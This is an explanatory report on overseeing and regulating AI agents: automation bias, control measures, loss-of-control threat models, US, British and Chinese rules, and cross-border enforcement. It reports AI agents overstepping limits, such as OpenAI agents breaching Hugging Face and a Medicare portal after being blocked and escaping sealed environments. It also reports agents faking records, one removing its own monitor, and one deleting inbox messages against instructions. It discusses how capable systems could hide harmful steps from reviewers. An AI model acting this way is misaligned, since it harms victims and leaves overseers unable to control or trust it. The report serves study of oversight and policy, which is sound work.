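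Tracing could fail too. The model's developer knows that the model may mistake data for instructions, but not which accounts the wholesaler has connected to it. The clerk who runs the agent knows the accounts but may think that nobody can fool it. The wholesaler could fix this by training one employee to understand the agent, giving her the authority to change its permissions, and telling her that she is responsible for what it does.

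Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. They also note that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful control over it. Similarly, a clerk who uses the wholesaler's agent to steal still has meaningful control over the agent. Meaningful human control therefore protects people much better from misprogramming and loss of control than from misuse.

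### Approving, supervising and setting limits

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and intervene when something looks wrong, or set limits in advance that software enforces. Approval gives the most control over a single action but takes the most time.

Suppose an agent takes 20 consequential actions an hour and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each. One agent needs ten minutes of attention an hour, which is manageable. A thousand agents take 20,000 actions an hour, which require about 167 hours of reviewing, so 167 reviewers must be working at any moment. Covering all 168 hours of the week with staff who work 40 would take about 700 employees, before holidays and breaks.

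The company could check a random 1% instead, which would take two people but leave 19,800 actions an hour unchecked. That might be enough to discover a widespread fault. If 200 of the 20,000 actions were harmful, the sample would contain at least one of them about 87% of the time. If only ten were harmful, the chance would be less than 10%. In either case, reviewers would usually see the action only after the agent had taken it. Checking the riskiest 1% would be better if the software choosing them could recognise a risky action.

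*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approving every action of an agent on a long task "impossible by construction". That is too strong for one slow agent but roughly true for a thousand. Even someone who only supervises 100 agents, each acting once every three minutes, would have to follow one action every 1.8 seconds, so in practice the supervisor relies on alarms.

### Do people notice a machine's mistakes?

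Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

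| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment measured trust in a supposed AI system rather than the safety of a real one.

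*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. Explaining the advice doesn't reliably solve the problem and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

Approving an agent's actions raises similar problems. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private financial records, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately still let through about 40% of the seven. They made only 18 decisions, so exhaustion was hardly the cause.

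Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They let through more of the excessive actions, about 60%. But they had chosen "ask me" instead of "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The result is evidence against rules that send the decision back to the user, but not against firm limits.

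Better displays may not be enough for meaningful human control. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's code, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether they were good or bad at finding the defects in a task, so a manager will learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

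People may also get worse at overseeing AI agents as the agents do more of the work. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get at the work they must take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and recommend rotating reviewers and having them keep doing some of the work themselves. Their evidence that AI agents have this effect is still early and comes partly from users' own reports.

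A randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model, had more encouraging results. General cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of the model's answers. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, they usually caught such errors, and assessments made with the model's help contained fewer errors overall. The 6.5% counts only the errors the cardiologists noticed. Still, specialists who have a patient's test results can check a model's answer against them, unlike a clerk who sees only an agent's summary of an invoice.

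### The duty in Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include some in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, so the duty probably wouldn't cover the wholesaler's payments agent. According to the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

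Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A provider can warn a hospital about automation bias, but the hospital decides how much time a radiologist has for each scan.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm each match separately. Two people who are shown the same high-confidence match may well make the same mistake, so the rule works best if each examines the evidence before seeing the other's answer.

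Regulators could make the duty to provide effective oversight more concrete by asking for a measured detection rate. An organisation would occasionally slip known errors into its reviewers' work and count how many they caught. A reviewer who approved 40% of these errors would need more time, better evidence or fewer cases, regardless of their training records.

### Controls that work while nobody is watching

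Some controls don't need anyone's constant attention. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, recommend examining three things that people can change without first settling what a model is capable of:

- **Deployment context** is the task together with the setting. A model that transcribes old military records poses much less danger than one that helps choose targets. Stix and colleagues would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.
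- **Affordances** are the means an agent has of affecting the world, such as an email connection or a way to open cloud accounts. They recommend removing any that the task doesn't require.
- **Permissions** determine what the agent may do with those means. An agent might be able to read a social media site but not post on it.

Limits on an AI agent should be enforceable outside the model. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to read, and the model could fail to follow it. A mail server that refused deletion requests from the agent would have protected the messages whatever the model did.

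Separating networks limits how far a fault can spread. The wholesaler's agent could run on a network with no route to the warehouse machinery. Somebody still has to check the separation regularly, because a configuration error can undo it. Such an error at Anthropic let its security tests reach real companies.

Delaying irreversible actions gives people time to stop software that acts faster than they can. Suppose a bank holds every payment to a new account for 24 hours. If an AI agent pays 300 false invoices to new accounts overnight, staff can still cancel the payments at nine in the morning. The delay has to be longer than the gap between checks, and the agent must not be able to shorten it.

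An identifier ties an agent to a responsible person. The wholesaler could register its agent with a trusted organisation, which would record who answers for it and issue a digital key. The agent's control program would sign each request with this key, and the bank would check the signature before acting. If something went wrong, the bank could block that one agent and call the person responsible. Identifiers might have shortened the nine days that OpenAI took to recognise its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but only if the agents had used them. Criminals won't register their agents, so services would have to refuse consequential requests from unidentified ones. Even then, an agent with a stolen key would look like somebody else's. The organisation could keep names private unless harm occurred, to protect people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

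Logs record what an agent did, when, and under whose authority. They don't prevent anything by themselves, but without them the wholesaler might not know which payments to reverse. They should be stored where the agent can't alter them, since OpenAI's agents faked records in July.

All these restrictions make agents less useful, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. If the wholesaler receives 50 invoices a day above the agent's €2,000 limit and each takes five minutes to check, staff will spend over four hours a day checking them. A 24-hour delay hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days, but it would make an agent that balances a power grid useless. Companies will be tempted to loosen the limits because they lose money every day by keeping them and have never experienced the disaster the limits prevent.

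### Would this work against a far more capable system?

Critics can object that people can't oversee a system much more capable than they are. It could hide a harmful step among thousands of harmless ones, or persuade a reviewer to approve it. This is a strong objection to approval and supervision. The participants in these experiments missed many mistakes even though nobody was trying to persuade them to overlook any, and AI has already out-persuaded champion debaters. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would probably not help much.

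Limits on access don't require anyone to outthink the system. An agent with no connection to the bank can't send a payment, however clever it is. But people have to build the limits, and a more capable system may find flaws they missed. OpenAI's agents got out of environments that their designers had meant to seal. Physically disconnecting a system leaves fewer openings than a software rule does, but it also rules out most of the work people buy agents to do.

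Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might also gain access by persuading users to grant them more permissions. Even a system that can only write advice affects the world if people follow it. Limits on access are therefore good protection against today's agents, and against stronger ones in narrow jobs, but they can't make a far more capable system both safe and widely useful. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* leaves open whether its methods would work for such a system, because nobody can have evidence yet.

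Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to erode the limits until some system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control. They think a serious malfunction would then be very likely sooner or later, even if researchers had solved misalignment. This conclusion depends on safeguards failing to improve faster than AI systems gain abilities and access. A constant 1% chance of such a malfunction per year adds up to about 63% over a century, but if better safeguards halved the chance every year, the total would never exceed about 2%.

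## What do national rules require, and who may order a shutdown?

Competition gives companies a reason to loosen the limits on their AI agents, and the usual remedy is a law that binds all of them. As of December 2026, however, the United States has no statute designed for shutting down a dangerous AI model, and the main duties aimed at developers of the most advanced models come from three states.

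### When a rule can act

Licensing applies earliest, because a government can forbid companies to train or release a model without permission, much as it forbids airlines to carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator certifies it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would create a mandatory testing programme under the Secretary of Energy. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would make AI companies renew a federal charter every ten years and put their high-risk systems through tests in isolated government facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

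A licensing office has to judge what a model will do before the public has used it, and tests can mislead. Legislators therefore often decide which models to regulate by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a company can estimate in advance. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

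That number is a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the new model.

Audits and incident reports apply while a system is in use. An auditor needs access to the company and a standard to judge it by. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at a panel on 1 December that lawmakers still had to define what an AI audit would measure. At the same event, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia raised the conflict of interest in companies choosing and paying their own auditors (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company can only report an incident it recognises, and OpenAI's staff failed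 to recognise one on 27 June.

Whoever can order an emergency shutdown must know which system is causing the harm, who can stop it, and what else will stop with it.

Liability applies after the harm, when victims sue. A court then has to establish who caused the damage and whether they should have prevented it. The prospect of paying damages encourages developers to be careful, but only up to what they can afford. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, the developer is worth $20 billion, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would save society an average of $1 billion a year but save the developer only $200 million, so the developer would have no financial reason to spend more than that on it each year.

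Compulsory insurance can help if insurers charge careless companies more. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. But AI insurers would have little past data for pricing a catastrophe, and a fault in one popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. Congress has done little on liability so far. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions only that a business leaders' group has asked for AI liability rules.

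### Law, promise and proposal in the United States

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force | Safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety disclosures, incident reports, a state oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits |
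| Executive Order 14409 | In force, binding on federal agencies | No mandatory licensing before release |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Internal and external auditors assess safety |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposal, under revision | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Proposal, in committee | Ability to shut down, emergency orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493) | Proposal, in committee | Pause on advanced AI, permanent ban on superintelligence |

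The state laws rely on disclosure and outside scrutiny rather than permission or shutdown orders. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In 2024, the state's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic and OpenAI both helped to shape the New York and Illinois laws. Their involvement may have made the duties more workable, but it also gave them a chance to keep out duties they disliked.

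At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could revoke the order. President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord of September 2026. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for future regulation but consists largely of voluntary measures, and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Nobody could fine a signatory for breaking its promise, though it would risk embarrassment.

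### Can federal law displace the states' laws?

Congress can pass a statute that overrides state laws, which is called preemption, but so far it has refused to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and it withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal rules already displace some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president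 nor the commission has the power to displace state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

Federal pressure may weaken state rules even if the group is right. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Fiefia's bill on advanced models cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia, a Republican, later beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary.

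Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Schruers's trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and worries that smaller firms will struggle to follow them all. The group estimates that preemption, or overriding state laws with federal ones, would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but this figure rests on its own assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI. A House draft of June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze on state laws, and Fiefia replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws.

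The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July with a clause barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, despite the word "new". In November, Trahan outlined a version that would set a minimum instead, so that Illinois, for example, could keep its audits if they protected people better than the federal ones.

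That change followed the November elections, in which Democrats won majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. The bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress on 22 November to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

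The new majorities take office in January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. None of the three speakers at the December panel expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

### Britain and China

Britain has no statute aimed at the most advanced models. Its regulators apply existing laws, and the UK AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation. In a crisis, ministers might try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Emergency regulations under that law lapse after 30 days at most, though ministers can issue new ones.

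China comes closer to licensing. Since 2023, companies that offer AI services to the public have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if those services could influence public opinion. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. A company would fall under it if it met all three of these conditions:

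- it operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing, at American cloud prices;
- it offers that system to others;
- it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition could exempt the newest models. If it applies to each model separately, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the bill wouldn't cover it until 2028. By then, its developer might have replaced it. As computing gets cheaper, the cost condition would also exempt larger training runs. Training that takes 50 million chip-hours costs $100 million at $2 per hour, but if the price fell to $1, it would cost $50 million and the system would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security could correct such problems, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

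Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut it down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving a hospital to a backup or an earlier version.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. New York's law allows 72 hours, and California's allows 15 days but only 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. The bill recognises four kinds of incident, all of which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

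- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

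After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Inspectors would verify this, and Congress would receive a report. The Secretary could not issue an order based only on a test showing that a model could black out a city, because the power begins only once an incident "has occurred".

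Violators would be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine could ruin a company that earned only $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company earning $20 billion a year would lose about $55 million of revenue each day it obeyed the order, so paying the fine might be cheaper. The government would then have to rely on the bill's other remedy, asking a federal court to intervene.

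### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, but the text on his website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied, because the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

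The testing exclusion could be argued either way. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and agents that have reached another company's servers are no longer in one. But OpenAI could reply that ExploitGym still counted as "other structured testing", a phrase the bill doesn't define.

A harder obstacle is that the bill would cover either model only if regulators treated OpenAI's models as a single technology. The research model behind most of the activity had no customers and no revenue. OpenAI sold the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was too new to have earned anything in 2025.

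Even if the bill had applied, it would probably have changed little. The 15-day reporting period would presumably have started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, so the report would have been due on 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It had also halted the test on the day it understood the problem, so the government could hardly have ordered a halt sooner. If the reporting period had instead started with the alarm on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

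The bill applies more clearly to some less harmful events. In October, an OpenAI agent removed its own monitor while doing ordinary work outside any test. Nobody was hurt, but this would be an incident under the bill if the agent ran on a covered model. Congress could remove this mismatch by covering internal use and excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) already covers internal use and would require developers to report any "loss of control", with no general exception for tests. But its definitions don't include that term. The breach met the United Nations panel's definition but not the stricter one from Bengio and colleagues, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

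### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses people in most fields of thought or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which generally means systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy one that was not already released.

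This threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, and Llama 3.1 exceeds it by a factor of almost four. Read literally, the pause would stop a university from adapting Llama 3.1, which anyone has been able to download since 2024. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence could adjust the threshold every year.

The pause would end only when that department had enough staff and had issued its safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A president who opposed AI could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant, while one who opposed regulation could shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

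People who recklessly broke some of the provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years or face a ten-year ban from the industry. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sen. Bernie Sanders' office wrote before the bill was introduced, compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and says companies would face a "corporate death penalty". It also says the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

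Regulators would have trouble deciding when a system has exceeded the limit. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that computers have long exceeded people at particular tasks, so somebody would have to decide how many tasks are too many. Developers could face 20 years in prison, so they could reasonably ask for a more precise test. Supporters can answer that a precise limit is useless if a system passes it before anybody has measured it, so development should pause at a level that looks too low.

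The bill has little chance of becoming law while Trump is president, although some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. Sanders intends to reintroduce it in January.

### Who decides, what stops, and on what grounds?

Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear "who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off, and when it’s justified", and the bills support this warning.

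The proposals differ on who could order a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act would give the power to Homeland Security, the FRONTIER Act to Commerce, the superintelligence ban to a new department, and Jayapal's proposal to federal inspectors. The department heads would all answer to the same president, so the choice of department matters less for preventing abuse than it might seem. It matters more for speed and competence, because the official in charge has to understand the system and know whom to call.

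The effect of a shutdown order is also uncertain. One model may serve hospitals, banks and the furniture wholesaler, so switching it off because of one agent would affect them all, though the Kill Switch Act also allows narrower orders against particular accounts. Even a complete shutdown would not stop scheduled payments or copies on other people's computers.

The grounds for ordering a restriction are the weakest part of the Kill Switch Act. Lieu says the bill is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm" (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)), but under the bill a loss-of-control scenario doesn't have to involve any harm. If a fraudster's email tricked the wholesaler's agent into paying him, the agent would be pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor the wholesaler intended. The Secretary could then order some restriction on the model, and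 the only limit would be that it had to be proportionate.

Its examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a system that disobeys its "developer or operator" in a high-stakes setting. Suppose a developer trains a military model to refuse unlawful orders, as a safeguard against abuse of power, and the model refuses one from the armed forces, its operator. An official could call the refusal a loss of control and use the shutdown power to order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The developer would answer that it intended the refusal, but the word "or" makes it unclear whose view would prevail.

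Governments have turned off technology to silence critics before. In January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government cut off almost all internet access in the country for about five days. An order against an AI company could be less conspicuous, because officials could cite a secret technical risk and competitors would quickly take over the company's customers. The California court's finding that the Trump administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism shows that the danger exists in democracies too.

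### Can safeguards prevent abuse?

The best reply is that the government can already do much of this without a shutdown law, as its orders against Anthropic showed. A well-drafted law could replace improvised orders with a procedure that courts and Congress can check.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict an advanced model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, though they could still cite a different ground, such as export control. The Secretary of Commerce would have to find a present or impending risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This trigger is much narrower than those in the Kill Switch Act. It also allows action before anyone has died, but officials can exaggerate a predicted disaster more easily than a past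 one.

Both bills provide for court review. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The FRONTIER Act would offer a faster administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, followed by review in court. Anthropic's first final judgment came six months after the president's order, and customers may not return to a company that has been offline that long.

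Time limits therefore matter as much as courts do. An order under the Kill Switch Act has no expiry date. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding.

Even 45 days is long for a decision based on early evidence. Suppose a shutdown costs $50 million a day and would prevent a $10 billion disaster if the alarm is real. A two-day order costs $100 million, so it is worth issuing if the chance of a real alarm is above 1%. A 90-day order costs $4.5 billion, so that chance would have to be above 45%. Congress could let officials act alone for two or three days on weak evidence and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Officials could then still act at once in a real emergency, but anyone using a shutdown to punish a critic would soon have to produce evidence.

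## Why are AI rules hard to enforce across borders?

A shutdown order works when the officials who issue it can punish whoever ignores it. The US government can punish OpenAI because the company's headquarters and senior staff are in the United States. Australian officials have much less power over the company, even when one of its agents breaks into an Australian government website.

### Six obstacles

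A state can forbid conduct abroad that causes harm at home, but its police and inspectors can't act in another country without that country's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this limit in 1927 in a case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. A government can therefore outlaw a foreign company's conduct but be unable to search the company's offices or seize its computers.

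Companies can also move. If one country requires expensive tests before a developer trains a model, the developer can train it somewhere else.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a recall order binds only the developer. The copies may be in countries that have no such rule.

Evidence is often abroad too. The victim's computers may record the break-in, but the agent's instructions and the log of its work are on the developer's servers. Police usually have to ask the other country's authorities to obtain such records, which can take months.

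An attacker can work through rented or hijacked computers in several countries, which can make it hard for authorities to identify the attacker or know whom to ask for help. They can't enforce a law against someone they haven't identified.

Finally, a state may gain by being lenient. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $10 billion of harm a year worldwide, but one lenient country is enough to undo it. If that country would suffer 2% of the harm, it saves $200 million a year by enforcing the rule. If it could earn $500 million a year by attracting companies that dislike the rule, it does better by not enforcing it, and other countries lose $9.8 billion. Rivalry between states adds to this incentive. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a reprinted Financial Times column, cites the historian Niall Ferguson's view that competition with China largely explains why the United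 States has not regulated the race among its own companies.

### The Australian Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models had to research public spending on medicine. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent broke into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California).

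The agent retrieved aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But the agent found a way in after the portal had blocked its requests. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

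Nobody in Australia noticed the incident. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) says OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, during a review of past agent activity begun after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI spent another 30 days checking the facts. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a public mailbox for reporting security flaws.

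Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency), and took the portal offline that evening. Because they had rated the impact as low, the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach five days later and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it.

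About 93 days passed between the breach and the message to the prime minister's office. The breach went undetected for 54 days, OpenAI then took 30 days to report it, and Australian officials took another nine to inform the prime minister's office. A law requiring developers to report incidents promptly could have removed most of the 30-day delay, but not the 54 days before detection.

In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew from the United States to face a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon said the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered"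 without OpenAI's email.

On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. They show that on 18 September officials were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did. The government now plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

### What Australia could and couldn't do

| Power | Australia's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Protect and examine its own systems | Had it, and used it once OpenAI's email arrived |
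| Prosecute computer intrusion | Had the offences, but they may not fit this case |
| Question the company | Could invite executives, but not compel people in the United States to attend |
| Seize records in the United States | Lacked it, and needed help from OpenAI or American authorities |
| Make developers report such incidents | Lacked it |
| Order a developer to restrict a dangerous model | Had no AI safety law giving it this power |

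The Australian government set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the law was "fit for purpose", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The country's main computer-intrusion offences can cover acts abroad that have results in Australia. But to prove unauthorised access to restricted data, prosecutors must show that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff apparently asked only for research, and the agent isn't a person. In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

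The existing duty to report data breaches did not apply either, because it covers organisations that lose personal information they hold, whereas OpenAI's agent had taken non-personal statistics from someone else. Australia is considering a duty to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called for a worldwide rule requiring developers to tell the victim when a rogue agent breaches a system (The Straits Times' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI*).

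Australia's difficulty in this case was that it knew nothing until OpenAI chose to email it, which a criminal would not have done. AI rules can also be hard to enforce because firms can move to another country and released model weights can't be recalled. Neither mattered here, because OpenAI didn't move and, as far as anyone knows, the agent ran on its servers.

Kwon's appearance suggests that Australia still had some influence over OpenAI, probably because the company wants to keep doing business there. A jurisdiction with a larger market can turn that kind of influence into law.

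### Reaching foreign companies through the market

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also applies to companies abroad when people in the EU use what their systems produce. An American developer with customers in Paris would therefore have to give up those customers to escape the Act, even if it moved its headquarters to Singapore. The Act doesn't cover military uses or systems built only for scientific research.

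Most foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU, so that officials have a contact. All providers must respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Arabic news site Arab48 points out that releasing such a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer.

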